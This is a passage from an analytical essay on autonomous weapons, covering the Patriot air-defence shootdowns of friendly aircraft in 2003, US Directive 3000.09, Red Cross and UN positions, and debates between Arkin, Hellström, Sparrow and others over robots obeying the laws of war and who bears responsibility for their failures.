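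A military robot delivering medicine might find a wounded man in its path. If delivery were its only goal, it would treat him as an obstacle and go round him. Designers can add a goal about casualties, but the robot still has to compare his needs with those of patients it can't see. Under the Geneva Conventions, only urgent medical reasons can justify treating one wounded person before another. The robot would therefore need to know how badly he is hurt, how many patients are waiting for the medicine and how long they can wait. The rule also covers wounded enemies, so a goal of helping only friendly soldiers would be inadequate.

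GCN wrote, without quoting Scheutz, that the technical requirements are not demanding in principle, because developers only have to build in enough sophistication and anticipate as many conditions as possible. Scheutz argues that such anticipation will always be incomplete. He told GCN that the people who deploy the robots would decide their ethical rules, and that he expected the rules to conform to national and international law. He also wanted robots to be able to justify their decisions to humans, which would help a commander correct the rules afterwards but wouldn't help the soldier.

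### The Patriot shootdowns

The best-documented military failures involve Patriot, a US Army air defence system that uses radar to find aircraft and missiles and fires missiles to intercept them. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator approves, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to base, killing both crew members. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), Patriot's computer classified threats partly by how they flew. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide. The Tornado met these criteria as it began its descent, and a symbol on the Patriot crew's screen showed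 a missile coming straight at them.

An electronic identification system should have prevented the mistake. A battery sends a signal to an aircraft, and a friendly aircraft replies automatically. The Tornado did not reply, probably because of a power failure that its cockpit instruments did not show. The battery could have tried a second, unencrypted type of signal, but nobody had loaded the codes for it. The battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and a poor picture of what else was in the sky.

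The crew had about a minute to decide. They had trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had little practice in recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its flight path changed.

The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter, based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. Broad criteria like these can include things that need a different response.

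#### Conditions the system did not fit

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, found that Patriot's operating rules, displays and software were a poor match for the war. The largely automatic system suited heavy missile attacks, but in 30 days Patriot engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights.

Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in all, or about one for every 20,000 flights. But it engaged only 11 targets, by the count in *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), so 18% of them were friendly. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and Patriot had engaged them all with the same two mistakes, the share would have been about 0.2%. Software that looks reliable in the war its designers imagined can therefore look dangerous in a different one.

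The Defense Science Board used a version of the large-numbers argument to explain the losses. Around 60 Patriot units may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very unlikely failure could happen. The Board also found that the identification system had performed poorly in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had made a serious effort to fix it. Patriot still did its main job well, as none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths.

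Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, thinks part of the problem is that engineers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there is little else to hit. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where there are many aircraft. Hawley calls its algorithms "brittle", meaning they could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. The Army originally advised against using automatic mode, but success against Iraqi missiles in 1991 made the Army overconfident.

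#### A repair that failed

After the Tornado was lost, commanders tried to add a human check. They left Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so they could not fire until someone made them ready.

Less than two weeks later, according to Hawley, radar interference produced a false missile track. The officer in charge of the battalion's command post ordered the launchers to ready status, intending only to prepare them. He either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries under his command were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired, destroying a US Navy F/A-18 and killing its pilot.

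This closely resembles Scheutz's sequence of repaired rules. The new check addressed the previous mistake, but only if the officer knew the state of every battery. An Army board recommended reprimanding him for failing to stop the engagement after the launch, a recommendation Hawley considered unfair. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports US Central Command's broader finding that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile.

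Accounts also differ on how much control humans had over the firing. War on the Rocks states that the Army was using an automated mode that could fire without human action, but the British inquiry found that the crew launched the missile at the Tornado. This difference may matter less than it seems, because a person who has a minute to approve a launch and has learned to trust the computer adds little protection.

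#### More control for the operators

The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Army switched its batteries to modes that required a person to order each launch. War on the Rocks credits this change with ending the shootdowns, but the main fighting was over within weeks, so there was little time for another shootdown to happen.

Operators also need to stay alert. An Army general described their work to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* recounts that the laboratory's review began with his concern about crews' "unwarranted trust in automation". Uber's test driver in Tempe had a similar job and failed at it for similar reasons.

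*Machine Failing* (2024) argues that the trouble starts when contractors write software without enough advice from the soldiers who will use it. In 1991, a Patriot battery failed to intercept a missile that killed 28 American soldiers in Saudi Arabia, because the battery's timing became less accurate the longer its computer ran. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a correction, but they did not treat it as urgent because they doubted anyone would run the computer for so long without restarting it. Closer contact with soldiers would probably have corrected this assumption, but *Machine Failing* concedes that even soldiers can't anticipate every situation in which they will use a system.

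Like most of the taxi failures, these deaths involved things that designers could have foreseen, such as broken equipment and long shifts. None of them required a cunning enemy, so they do not show how badly Patriot would perform against one who deliberately exploited its classification rules.

### What the Pentagon requires

Under US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, autonomous weapons must allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. The directive does not require a person to approve every shot.

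Developers must test these weapons in realistic conditions and against adversaries who adapt and use feasible countermeasures. The weapons must complete an engagement within the time and area the commander intended, or stop or ask an operator before continuing. Designers must also minimise the likelihood and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements. An unintended engagement is a use of force that harms people or things that commanders and operators did not mean to target, or that causes unacceptable levels of harm to civilians. By this definition, both Patriot shootdowns were in effect unintended engagements, even though the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado meant to fire at what they saw.

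Semi-autonomous weapons attack only targets that an operator has selected. The directive forbids them to choose new targets if they lose contact, for example because of jamming. However, they could still strike a target whose surroundings have changed since the operator selected it, such as a truck that has stopped beside a school.

Testing against people who are trying to defeat the weapon is much better than testing against random conditions, but the testers can use only the tricks they think of. Testing also helps only if the military acts on the results, and the Army did not act on what testing found about Patriot's identification system. The directive requires a senior review for some weapons, but the department can waive it when the military need is urgent, which is also when commanders are most likely to send a weapon somewhere unfamiliar.

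### The Red Cross and the United Nations

The International Committee of the Red Cross treats unpredictability as a problem for the person who activates an autonomous weapon. That person does not choose the particular target or know exactly when and where the weapon will strike, because it strikes when something in its surroundings matches a general description. In 2021, the committee recommended banning autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, as well as those that target people. It recommended limiting the rest by type of target, area, duration and the presence of civilians.

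Even a simple machine can be unpredictable in this sense. Engineers know how a landmine works, but the soldier who lays one does not know who will step on it. Better software would therefore not address the committee's concern unless it also helped users predict whom the weapon will harm. Limits on where and how long the weapon operates can do this, since fewer unexpected people will enter a small area in ten minutes than a whole city in a week.

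No treaty specifically on autonomous weapons is in force. In 2023, the countries that belong to the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons asked an expert group to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to a review conference scheduled for November 2026. The group works by consensus, so a few governments can block a proposal that most support.

There is little public evidence from current wars about how well weapons choose their own targets. In Ukraine, jamming has encouraged both sides to use drones that keep steering towards a target after losing contact with the operator who chose it. News reports often confuse these with drones that choose their own targets. A UN panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used drones programmed to attack without a data link, but it did not establish that one had killed anybody in this mode. Armies have reasons to conceal what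 their weapons do, manufacturers have reasons to exaggerate it, and it is rarely possible to tell from wreckage who or what selected the target. There is no reliable count from which to estimate how often such weapons choose badly.

### Could robots obey the laws of war better than soldiers?

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, argues that armed robots could eventually break the laws of war less often than human soldiers do. A robot does not have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it is more certain. It won't panic or take revenge for a dead friend. Arkin cites a 2006 US Army survey in which about one in ten of the soldiers and marines questioned in Iraq admitted to mistreating civilians or needlessly damaging their property. His design for such a robot includes a component that checks each proposed use of force against legal constraints and blocks any that would break them.

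As with driverless taxis, Scheutz's conclusion could be true even if military robots had a better record than humans. Holding fire when in doubt also seems a good general rule.

Critics usually reply that the robot has to recognise when the law protects someone. It is illegal to attack people who clearly intend to surrender or are incapacitated by wounds, as long as they do nothing hostile. A raised white cloth may be a flag or a bandage. A wounded man crawling towards a rifle may want the rifle or the radio beside it. The correct interpretation can depend on what happened a minute ago, what the person's companions are doing and local customs that no designer knew about.

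*On the Moral Responsibility of Military Robots* (Hellström, 2012) treats telling combatants from civilians as mainly a technical problem. Doing so in real conditions would require breakthroughs in recognising objects and understanding situations, which Arkin's early designs deliberately set aside. Software now recognises objects far better than it did in 2012. But even perfect recognition of an object, such as a piece of cloth, would not establish what a person meant by it.

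Arkin can answer that an expendable robot should wait. This works if the robot detects its own uncertainty and nobody else is in danger. But Patriot's computer warned its crew of a missile without indicating any uncertainty, and a robot that waits while guarding a field hospital may let an attacker in. An opponent who learned of the rule could also pretend to surrender. Faking surrender to kill or capture someone is a crime, but the robot would still have to decide whether the next person who raised his hands was really surrendering.

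Designers can avoid much of this by restricting the weapon. Phalanx, a gun that defends ships against missiles, fires automatically only within a predefined "kill box" where no civilians are allowed. Hellström thinks such limits will be of little use for robots that move freely, because those robots will meet situations nobody has seen before. This seems right for city patrols, where Arkin's comparison also has the least evidence. If robots there share software, misunderstanding one local gesture could lead all of them to shoot people who were surrendering, even if their overall record was better than soldiers'.

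### Responsibility for what nobody foresaw

After an unlawful killing, people will want to know who was responsible. Hellström approaches this question using a measure he calls autonomous power, "the amount and level of actions, interactions and decisions" that a machine can manage on its own. A landmine is fully autonomous but has very little autonomous power, because all it can do is explode when pressed. Hellström proposes that people become more inclined to hold a robot responsible as its autonomous power increases. He cites an experiment in which people blamed a delivery robot more for its errors when it decided for itself whether to continue than when it asked for confirmation.

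Hellström accepts that people's inclination to hold robots responsible may not be justified. Learning makes responsibility harder to assign, because it leaves developers and users with less control. The philosopher Robert Sparrow concluded that armies should not use such robots, since nobody could fairly be blamed and the machine could not really be punished. Hellström replies that a robot that changes its behaviour in response to praise and blame might be a suitable target for them. Alternatively, a society could accept collective responsibility, as it does for road deaths.

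Neither reply is very convincing. "Punishing" a learning robot would amount to retraining it, and St Amant and colleagues object that a robot does not care what happens to it. The traffic comparison fails because most people who risk being hit by cars also benefit from roads, while a villager whom a foreign army's robot kills by mistake did not share in the decision or the benefit.

St Amant and colleagues instead trace responsibility to people by asking whether a person could have foreseen the moral consequences of the robot's behaviour and whether that person could have acted differently. In their version of the convoy case, a driverless truck hits the man in the road and no ambush follows. If an unpredictable dust storm hid him, nobody is responsible for the failure to detect him. If conditions were as expected, the people who set up the operation are responsible, and the designers share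 that responsibility if they did not tell the commander about the sensors' limits.

By these tests, many people share responsibility for the loss of the Tornado: those who wrote the broad criteria, those who sent the battery into action without its equipment, and those who taught the crew to trust the screen. The crew had the least time and information. People are free of responsibility only when an event was unforeseeable, and most of the recorded failures were foreseeable. Even a commander who releases a robot that will keep learning can foresee that it may change in ways nobody has checked. Directive 3000.09 requires new tests when learning changes how a weapon operates, and a commander who skips them knowingly risks other people's lives.
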